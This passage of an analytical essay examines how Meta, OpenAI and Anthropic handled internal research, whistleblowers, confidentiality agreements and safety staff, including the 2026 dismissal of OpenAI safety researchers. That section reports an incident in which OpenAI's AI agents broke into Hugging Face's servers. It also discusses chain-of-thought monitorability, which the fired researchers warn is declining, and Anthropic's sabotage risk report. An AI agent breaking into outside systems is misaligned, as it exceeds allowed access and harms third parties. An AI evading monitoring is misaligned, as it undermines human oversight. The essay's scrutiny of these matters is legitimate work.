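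The figure came from a 2019 survey in six countries. Researchers asked each person about six difficult experiences, chosen at random from a longer list. People who had been through at least one of the six in the past 30 days then answered more questions about one of those, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. The "one in three" is therefore a share of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, published more of the answers in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). The "worse" figures in the last two rows are 100 minus the sum of the other answers.

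| Teenage girls who reported this problem | Instagram made it better | No impact | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Raychoudhury pointed out that on 11 of 12 issues, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. She also objected that the research had not measured cause and effect. In notes it added to *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, Facebook said that fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image. A random sample of 150 girls would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be from 25 to 40 percent. These girls were not a random sample, which adds an error of unknown size.

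Other figures were even less reliable. The claim that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression came from a slide summarizing focus groups with 40 people, whom researchers had recruited because they were struggling. The Journal also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram. Facebook replied that these percentages represented 16 of the roughly 2,600 people surveyed.

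These are good reasons not to call Instagram "toxic" on this evidence, but they do less to defend the company. Facebook's own staff wrote the misleading slide title, and the Journal mentioned that the slide was about girls who had the problem. Any weakness that prevents the survey from showing that Instagram harms girls who dislike their bodies also prevents it from showing that Instagram helps lonely girls. Raychoudhury's reply concentrated on the smaller, earlier studies, but the Journal also described larger ones from 2021, in which Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to records of what they had seen on the app.

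Top executives reviewed the research, and staff cited it in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg. One result was Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on a post. In a pilot, it did not improve users' well-being. Executives recommended it to Zuckerberg anyway, arguing that the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. Facebook introduced it as an option in May 2021. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, publicly acknowledged that it made little difference to how people felt.

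Larger changes threatened what made the app popular. In March 2021, researchers suggested showing users less celebrity content about beauty and fashion. An employee asked on the message board whether that content wasn't the reason teenagers used the app. A former researcher told the Journal, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses."

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, denied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that the company ignored inconvenient findings. He wrote that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits, so a company can reject an idea without ignoring the research behind it. He was right about that, but nobody outside the company could check whether Facebook had weighed the drawbacks and benefits fairly. When two senators asked for the research in August 2021, Facebook declined to send it, saying that confidentiality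 promoted "frank and open dialogue" among its staff. That March, Zuckerberg had told Congress that social apps could benefit mental health, but he did not mention his own researchers' less favorable findings.

### What Sophie Zhang could not stop

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, worked at Facebook from 2018 to 2020 on a team that dealt with fake likes and comments. In 2018 she found that staff of the president of Honduras, Juan Orlando Hernández, were running hundreds of fake pages that praised him. She could investigate and report such cases, but other teams decided whether to remove the accounts. Zhang said Facebook took nearly a year to act in Honduras and more than a year to act against a similar operation that supported Azerbaijan's ruling party.

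Zhang told The Guardian in 2021 that she had warned several senior people, who agreed that the problem was real but gave priority to the United States, Western Europe and cases likely to attract bad press. Facebook fired her in September 2020 for poor performance. She says she had neglected routine work to pursue cases of political manipulation, and that she turned down about $64,000 in severance pay so that she could speak freely. The company rejected her description of its priorities and said it had taken down more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts.

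As with Ed Pierson at Boeing, managers agreed with her and little happened for months. She could not tell from her position whether the delay came from indifference or from a shortage of investigators. Either way, Facebook had left a junior employee to choose which countries' politics to look into.

### Lawyers and locked groups

Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that the company responded to the leak by restricting its research (Sattizahn, 2025, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*). He said it closed internal groups where staff had shared findings, required researchers on sensitive subjects to get a lawyer's approval for each stage of their work, and told them how to word their reports. In one of his studies of virtual reality headsets, 44 percent of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. He says Meta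 then removed questions about emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to have.

Cayce Savage, who led research on children's safety in VR until 2023, gave a similar account. She said in her testimony, *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), that the company told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children suffered in VR and made her feel that pressing the matter would put her job at risk. Managers described the restrictions as protection for the researchers in case of another leak. In her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), she described a colleague who gave her a thorough document on the bullying of children on Facebook and asked her not to share it or say where she got it. The subject had become so undiscussable that two people paid to study harm to children had to exchange evidence in secret.

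Meta disputes nearly all of this. A spokesperson told Fox News the claims were "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. The company said it had never banned research on young people and, since the start of 2022, had approved nearly 180 VR-related studies on issues including youth safety and well-being. It also said that its lawyers advise researchers but never edit results, and that it changed its procedures to make research more accurate. Savage and Sattizahn replied that they had never alleged a total ban. Sattizahn (2025) wrote in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that lawyers had edited the results in almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosures.

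The two sides also disagree about an interview in Germany. According to PBS News, a teenage boy told Sattizahn that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother in VR, and Sattizahn's supervisor ordered the recording deleted. Meta said that any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws on children's data. The researchers replied that those laws did not apply, because the boy's mother had consented and they had not questioned the younger child. That reading is doubtful, since European privacy law covers information about an identifiable person no matter who supplies it. The law would still have allowed Meta to keep an anonymous account of the allegations, but the final report left them out.

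A court ruling gives the researchers some support. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users and obtained four internal documents that Meta tried to take back as confidential legal advice. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes researchers passing on advice from Meta's lawyers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research on teenagers. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to obscure its liability, and ruled that it could not withhold the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

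Other judges have been more cautious. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California protected certain Meta documents about the company's research on young users. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had opposed Williams's order as a threat to routine legal advice, reports that the D.C. appeals court let the order stand in July 2026 only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error".

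### Attaullah Baig and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued the company in September 2025 under the law that protects whistleblowers at publicly traded companies. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data without adequate controls, that WhatsApp failed to stop hackers from taking over large numbers of accounts, and that his managers gave him worse reviews and eventually fired him for reporting these problems. Meta says that it fired him for poor performance and that he has distorted its security work. It also notes that the Labor Department dismissed his earlier complaint.

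Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Her 2017 severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company, much like the terms OpenAI had used for departing staff. Meta took the dispute to a private arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks while the case went on. He did not rule on whether the book was true. Meta calls the book false and says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behavior. She says the company retaliated against her for reporting sexual harassment by her boss. Meta says an investigation cleared him.

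The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a best seller. She also testified to the Senate in April 2025. But Meta could still stop her from discussing the book in interviews, and her former colleagues could see how long a severance agreement may remain in force.

### What the trials of 2026 established

Internal documents reached juries in 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman identified as KGM sued over harm she attributed to social media. The Public's Radio reported that her lawyers showed the jury a Meta document arguing that to "win big with teens", the company had to attract them before their teens. Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram required users to be at least 13. In March, the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded $6 million, of which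 Meta was to pay 70 percent.

A day earlier, jurors in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. The jurors had reviewed internal correspondence and considered specific public statements by Zuckerberg and Mosseri. Whether a company misled consumers is easier to decide than whether an app makes teenagers depressed, because a jury can compare what executives knew with what they told the public.

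Meta said that teen mental health is too complex to link to one app, and AP (2026) reported in July that the company had appealed the Los Angeles verdict. That verdict concerned one person and does not show how many others Instagram has harmed.

Two trials that might have examined Meta's handling of its research ended early. In Tennessee, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta had kept the key findings of a large study of young Instagram users from its own employees (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). In federal court in Oakland, the states opened by accusing Meta of hiding research. On August 26, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states. It also accepted new safety measures, including limits on daily use (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with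 states in landmark trial*).

### How far the comparison with a crash holds

Investigators can usually find out what caused a crash, because it has a known date and leaves a wreck to examine. It is harder to tell whether Instagram contributed to a teenager's depression, since a teenager who uses the app for hours a day may have been unhappy before and turned to it for company. Experts disagree about how much social media contributes. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, told Michigan Public (2021) that large peer-reviewed studies of young people and media had found few correlations, and called the results "mostly null". The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, whom the Journal interviewed, see a serious danger.

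This makes it harder to blame Facebook's executives for doubting their researchers. It also means that outsiders may be unable to tell a sincere demand for better proof from a defensive routine. Zuckerberg told Haidt that he thought the research literature was contradictory, but an executive who wanted to protect revenue could have said the same.

NASA had 23 usable flights and could not launch shuttles in the cold as an experiment. Facebook, however, can experiment by giving one version of an app to some users and another version to the rest, as it did when it tested hiding likes. A trial of a few weeks will miss harm that builds up slowly, and users in one group affect their friends in the other, but such experiments would still show more about cause than asking 150 girls how Instagram made them feel. Part of the uncertainty about cause therefore came from the company's own choices about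 which experiments to run and publish.

### Whether leaks stop the research

Haugen's critics can argue that her leak made Meta, and perhaps other companies, less willing to look for harm, because employees can't leak research that was never done. After the 2026 verdicts, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) made the related point that Meta had hired researchers to show it took risks seriously, and their work could become a liability.

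The testimony supports this, but the timing suggests more than one cause. Sattizahn dates the new restrictions to the fall of 2021, immediately after the leak and about a year before courts combined many of the lawsuits against Meta into one proceeding. Savage says scrutiny of her work kept increasing, and she doubts she could have published her early 2022 reports in 2023. The four documents in the D.C. case date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already a defendant. The leak probably started the restrictions, and the lawsuits then gave lawyers a stronger reason to tighten them. Meta also cut about 20,000 jobs in that period, which would have reduced research anyway.

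Meta's figure of nearly 180 approved studies cannot settle the matter, because the company gave no figure for earlier years. Some approved studies may not have taken place. Savage says Meta approved her project on how to identify underage users and later shut it down. The figure would also include any study from which lawyers had removed questions about emotional harm.

Better evidence would come from Meta's own records. An auditor could count, for each year from 2018, how many studies of harm researchers proposed and finished, which questions the company removed, and how many employees could open the reports. The auditor could then compare the change at Meta with the change at similar companies that had no leak:

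effect of the leak = (Meta after − Meta before) − (others after − others before)

In a hypothetical case where Meta's completed studies of harm fell from 60 a year to 30 while other companies' fell from 60 to 50, the leak would account for a loss of about 20 a year. This method would probably understate the effect, since people at the other companies also read about Haugen and may have cut back. It would also need a correction for the lawsuits.

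How much such a loss matters depends on what the research would have changed. Well before the leak, Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook's well-being researchers could only make suggestions, which leaders could reject. The reshare fix for civic and health posts shows that leaders sometimes accepted them. But Savage says Instagram made educating parents a priority only after Haugen's disclosures. The states' investigation, which led to the $17 billion settlement, also came after the Journal's articles.

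## OpenAI: exit agreements and the dismissal of safety researchers

OpenAI's leaders have said for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so an employee who says the same breaks no taboo. The company's conflicts with its safety staff have mostly concerned confidentiality, both what employees may tell outsiders while they work there and what they may say after they leave.

### An agreement that nobody could mention

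Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, focusing on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting safety second to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. On May 11, he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He said he had given up equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth by refusing. The equity had vested, so he had already earned it, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

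Six days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the agreement barred departing employees for life from criticizing OpenAI or doing anything that might harm its finances or reputation. It also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign the agreement, or signed and then violated it, risked losing vested equity. AIWI supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, and Kokotajlo belongs to one of its campaigns, so it is not a neutral source. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for the equity provision and did not deny that it existed.

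The people Argyris studied usually did not plan to hide the fact that a subject was undiscussable, but OpenAI's exit agreement required this in writing. Former employees promised not to criticize the company, and a secrecy clause stopped them from telling anyone, including a reporter who asked about OpenAI, that a contract was the reason for their silence.

Secrecy made the ban on criticism more harmful because it misled people about what the silence meant. Outsiders who know that former staff have promised not to criticize a company can disregard the lack of complaints, but those who don't know will probably take it as a good sign, even though departing researchers would be equally silent whether they were content or alarmed. Current employees could not learn what their former colleagues thought, and new recruits did not know to ask about the terms before accepting equity as part of their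 pay.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, wrote that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo refused. More than 500 people may have signed. If one departing employee in 200 had been willing to refuse, the chance of 500 in a row signing would have been 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 percent. This is a rough guide to how well the threat worked, because someone may have refused quietly, and colleagues influence one another. OpenAI says it never canceled anyone's vested equity, but a departing employee could have tested the threat only by risking what might be most of their savings.

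Because the rule was in writing, one refusal was enough to expose it. An unwritten habit of silence is harder to reverse, since employees have no document to show a reporter and the company has no clause to delete. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the Vox article, and the next day Altman publicly promised not to cancel any former employee's vested equity. The company then said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and release former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, but Vox later reported evidence that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it.

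Kokotajlo could now criticize the company without losing his equity. According to Fortune (2024), he and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". He still could not disclose everything he knew, because he had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when he joined. OpenAI released most people from their non-disparagement agreements, which restrict even opinions based on public facts, but it kept the confidentiality agreements.

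### Leike's resignation and Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he left in May 2024, within hours of the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever. On May 17, the day of the Vox article, Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

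By his own account, Leike took his objections to the people who could act on them, and they put other things first. He was overruled rather than silent. He gave up his position at OpenAI as a result, but soon continued his career at Anthropic.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, in April 2024 after accusing him of leaking information. *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cautions that the detailed account of what happened is Aschenbrenner's own. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent three outside researchers a planning document on safety and security, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had also given board members a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said OpenAI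 told him this memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner does not deny sharing the document. He and OpenAI disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the company would have fired him for sharing it if he had not written the memo. If everyone bends confidentiality rules a little, a manager can easily use a violation as a pretext for firing a critic, but an employee who broke a rule can also blame the dismissal on the criticism. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar documents but had not criticized the company.

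### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo helped organize it. The letter argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", in words that Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling the public about risks. It asked companies to commit to four principles:

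1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
2. Give employees an anonymous way to report their concerns.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Do not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand, and a spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline the company had opened that spring. She also said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The fourth demand was the hardest to accept because it would have let employees decide that the company's procedures had failed and that they could therefore disclose its secrets. The signers tried to limit this by accepting that employees should first use an adequate internal process if one existed.

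Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. Readers could not check the accusation. The signers could answer that confidentiality prevented them from giving details, but someone with no details could say the same. Confidentiality rules therefore weaken honest critics by withholding their evidence and by making them hard to tell apart from people who have none.

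Six signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven named signers, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was working at one of the two companies, and he still leads a research team there. Saunders and another signer, Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Signing openly does not seem to have ruined the named signers' careers, but nearly all of them had already left the employer they were criticizing.

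### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of a break-in that summer by its AI agents into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, six days of access for the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

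A week after their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They say that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak added on X that OpenAI had told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

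Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

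If the letter is accurate, Balesni acted in good faith, but he may still have broken the rules. An executive who supports a project has not necessarily approved every document shared outside the company. Balesni may also have decided which details were sensitive when the company thought someone else should decide. His messages to his managers would show how much they knew and what they approved.

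The three also deny leaking information for an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their efforts to persuade companies to limit such designs. This is a plausible reason to believe they didn't leak deliberately, though one of them could still have made a careless remark.

Wang says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. OpenAI should have both requests and a log of what she opened, which could confirm her account or show that she left something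 out.

On the METR work, the letter says that the investigation had no precedent, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak followed the policies as they stood. OpenAI says that the three broke "clear policies". Both accounts could be true if the company had a clear general rule against sharing certain information but no settled rule about how it applied to an outside investigator examining the company's records. Comparing dated copies of the policies with the dates of the messages that OpenAI objected to would show which policies existed when Korbak and Balesni acted.

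Finally, the three say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work as they used to. Wang wrote that the message to the remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". This account is secondhand, since the three no longer work there, and it supports their case. But the interviews by Milliken and colleagues also give reason to expect such fear, since the remaining staff could hardly miss three safety researchers losing their jobs in one week.

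### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work". On October 9, after the letter appeared, it said a thorough investigation had found the violations. The company called the violations a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

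The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a slightly fuller statement. OpenAI said that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling, in NPR's paraphrase, "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that some of the alleged mishandling involved such work, which would be consistent with what Korbak says OpenAI told him.

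OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the letter's three recommendations: embed outside safety auditors, as Altman had promised in September; keep frontier models monitorable; and support open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and those elsewhere. The two sides still dispute why these three people no longer work at OpenAI, though they publicly agree on the recommendations.

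### What outsiders cannot tell

A few days after the firings, Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that nobody outside the company knew exactly what information the researchers had allegedly shared, or with whom. Bloomberg had reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. U.S. Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, declined to take a position without more facts, though he thought no law protected disclosures to private safety organizations and probably none should.

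Bullock's caution still seems right. The public has two accounts from parties with a great deal to lose, and METR, which received some of the communications, declined to comment. Even if OpenAI published the violations, its motive would remain uncertain, as in Aschenbrenner's case. Outsiders would need to know whether employees who didn't work on safety kept their jobs after handling information in similar ways. That comparison could also vindicate the company if it showed that OpenAI had fired salespeople or engineers for less serious violations.

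It is also uncertain whether the three had challenged a safety claim. They had studied the monitorability of frontier models, and their letter warns that it is getting worse and that companies should not build models that reduce it further. But the letter does not describe a meeting in which they told OpenAI that a particular model was unsafe and someone took offense. It mostly defends their right to consult outsiders, so their case differs from those of Boisjoly at Thiokol and Pierson at Boeing.

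### Why an unclear rule deters careful people

Colleagues respond to what they can see, which is the same whatever OpenAI's motive was. Three people who worked on safety are gone, two of them worked closely with outsiders, and the company has not said publicly what they did wrong. Even an employee who fully believes OpenAI's account does not know which action to avoid.

The risk builds up quickly for someone whose job is to talk to evaluators. Suppose such an employee thinks that any given message has one chance in 100 of containing something the company will later call a violation. After 100 messages, the chance of at least one violation is

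1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

With a clear rule and someone to ask, the employee could check the doubtful messages and bring this close to zero. Otherwise, the safest course is to write less and leave out the unfamiliar technical details that an evaluator most needs. People who worry about breaking rules will cut back the most, while a careless colleague may not change. If the evaluators then find fewer problems, their report may make the company's safety claim look stronger than it is.

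OpenAI has described the confidentiality and publication terms that govern its work with outside testers. Those terms do not address the letter's request for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

### The case for keeping secrets

OpenAI has good reasons to protect information. Details of its infrastructure could help an attacker, and describing a model design that is hard to monitor could help competitors build it. Safety staff have often worried about leaks too. Aschenbrenner wrote in his memo that the company guarded its secrets too loosely, and Korbak and colleagues were upset that somebody had leaked information about model designs.

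Secrecy can make outside scrutiny easier, because a company will not give evaluators access to its internal records if it expects employees to hand over whatever they think is relevant. It has to be able to decide what information leaves the company and to dismiss people who ignore that decision. OpenAI may also be unable to present its evidence against the three without revealing the information it wanted to protect or risking a lawsuit.

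These reasons justify having rules and enforcing them, but not making them hard to understand. Without discussing any individual, OpenAI could tell its staff which kinds of information need approval, who can give it, and whether written approval from a manager protects an employee if the company later changes its mind. Although this would not help a person who wanted to expose something the company refused to disclose, it would help the much larger number of people who only want to do their jobs without getting fired.

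Confidentiality also restricts specific warnings more than general ones. An OpenAI employee can tell a newspaper that AI could kill everyone, since that is an opinion and many executives have said similar things. To show outsiders that a particular safeguard does not work, the employee would probably need to disclose test results, system designs or internal messages, all of which the company can treat as secret. Employees can therefore safely give general warnings that are hard to act on, but may lose their jobs for disclosing evidence that could stop a release.

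### The petition that 394 employees signed

The best evidence that fear had not silenced OpenAI's employees is a petition from July 2026, two months before the dismissals. Pacing the Frontier (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this progress. The letter from Korbak and colleagues credits Wang with coining the term "pacing" and says 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, about a third of the total.

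Some of them attached blunt comments to their names, whereas Boeing employees did not publish statements like these about the 737 MAX. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development.

| | "Right to Warn", June 2024 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
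|---|---|---|
| Signers | 13 current and former employees | 1,171 employees |
| From OpenAI | 11, with all 4 current employees anonymous | 394, including the chief scientist and chief research officer |
| Addressed to | AI companies | The U.S. government |
| Main request | Freedom to criticize and to disclose risks | Tools for controlling the pace of AI development |
| OpenAI's response | Defended its record and welcomed debate | Backed the aim |

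The table suggests that discussing catastrophic risk had become much easier by 2026, but the two documents also made different requests. The petition blames competition among companies and countries and does not criticize any employer or product. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI's official account said the world would eventually have to control the pace of AI, and offered to work on the tools with other labs under U.S. government leadership. Some critics suspected the leading companies of using regulation to their own advantage.

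Signing a petition alongside the chief scientist is closer to what Burris called supportive voice than to challenging voice, even though the petition is about catastrophe. More than 1,000 people had signed within about a day, so many of them probably signed before OpenAI publicly endorsed it, which took some courage. Still, the signatures show only that employees felt free to ask for a general slowdown in AI, not whether they would have felt free to say that OpenAI's next model should not be released.

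The three former employees offer stronger evidence of openness. They write that until their dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. This is more believable because people with a grievance seldom praise their former employer. But the praise also helps their case, because if consulting outsiders was normal in September, firing people for it in October looks unfair. Their account would be consistent with a culture that was open and had never needed to write down its limits, because managers and staff trusted one another to know them.

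Such a culture can change quickly once trust is lost. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to publicly reaffirm its openness and spell out its rules for dealing with outside groups, so that employees know what is allowed. OpenAI said in October that it agreed with the recommendations. Two weeks later, EconoTimes still described a dispute over how staff could work with outside evaluators as unresolved, and by early December the company did not appear to have published any new rules.

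## Anthropic: open warnings of catastrophe and doubts about safety claims

Anthropic looks like a counterexample to the idea that companies make catastrophic risk undiscussable. Former OpenAI employees founded the company, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 to develop AI more cautiously. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes long public essays about how AI could go disastrously wrong.

But "catastrophic risk" covers several subjects, and employees may be free to raise one and not another. The remarks in this table are invented.

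| Subject | What an employee might say | What the company would have to do if it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI could be catastrophic | "AI might kill everyone within ten years." | Nothing in particular |
| A safety claim is weak | "Our monitoring would miss this kind of sabotage." | Run more tests, or narrow or withdraw the claim |
| The company should stop | "We should not train the next model." | Give up revenue and perhaps its lead |

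Defensive routines are likely to be strongest where agreeing with a concern would require the company to give up the most. A company could, for example, talk about human extinction every day and still have no meeting where anyone can propose canceling a model.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies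 should not decide alone whether to build such AI systems. He called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

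He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be unlikely to increase its value.

In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He did not accuse the company of making a false safety claim.

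Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

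Hubinger took a greater risk than the employees who signed a petition in July alongside their own executives. He told the public that his employer had no solution to the problem he was responsible for, and there is no sign that Anthropic punished him for it. He seems to have meant what he wrote. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger managed until Benton left Anthropic's safety team that summer, vouched for him. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) noted that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before there was money in language models.

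It is less clear what a junior engineer could learn from this. Hubinger was a senior researcher long known for worrying about AI, and he paired his warning with praise for the company's efforts. His estimate also did not contradict any of Anthropic's safety claims. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which he had reviewed internally in October 2025, put the risk of models' misaligned actions contributing to catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". But that report covered the models in use in the summer of 2025, while Hubinger's estimate covered a decade of much stronger ones.

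### Why a warning may leave the decision unchanged

Anthropic seems to have made it unlikely that employees will be punished for saying that AI is dangerous. Their warnings may still be futile because of how staff justify continuing to develop it.

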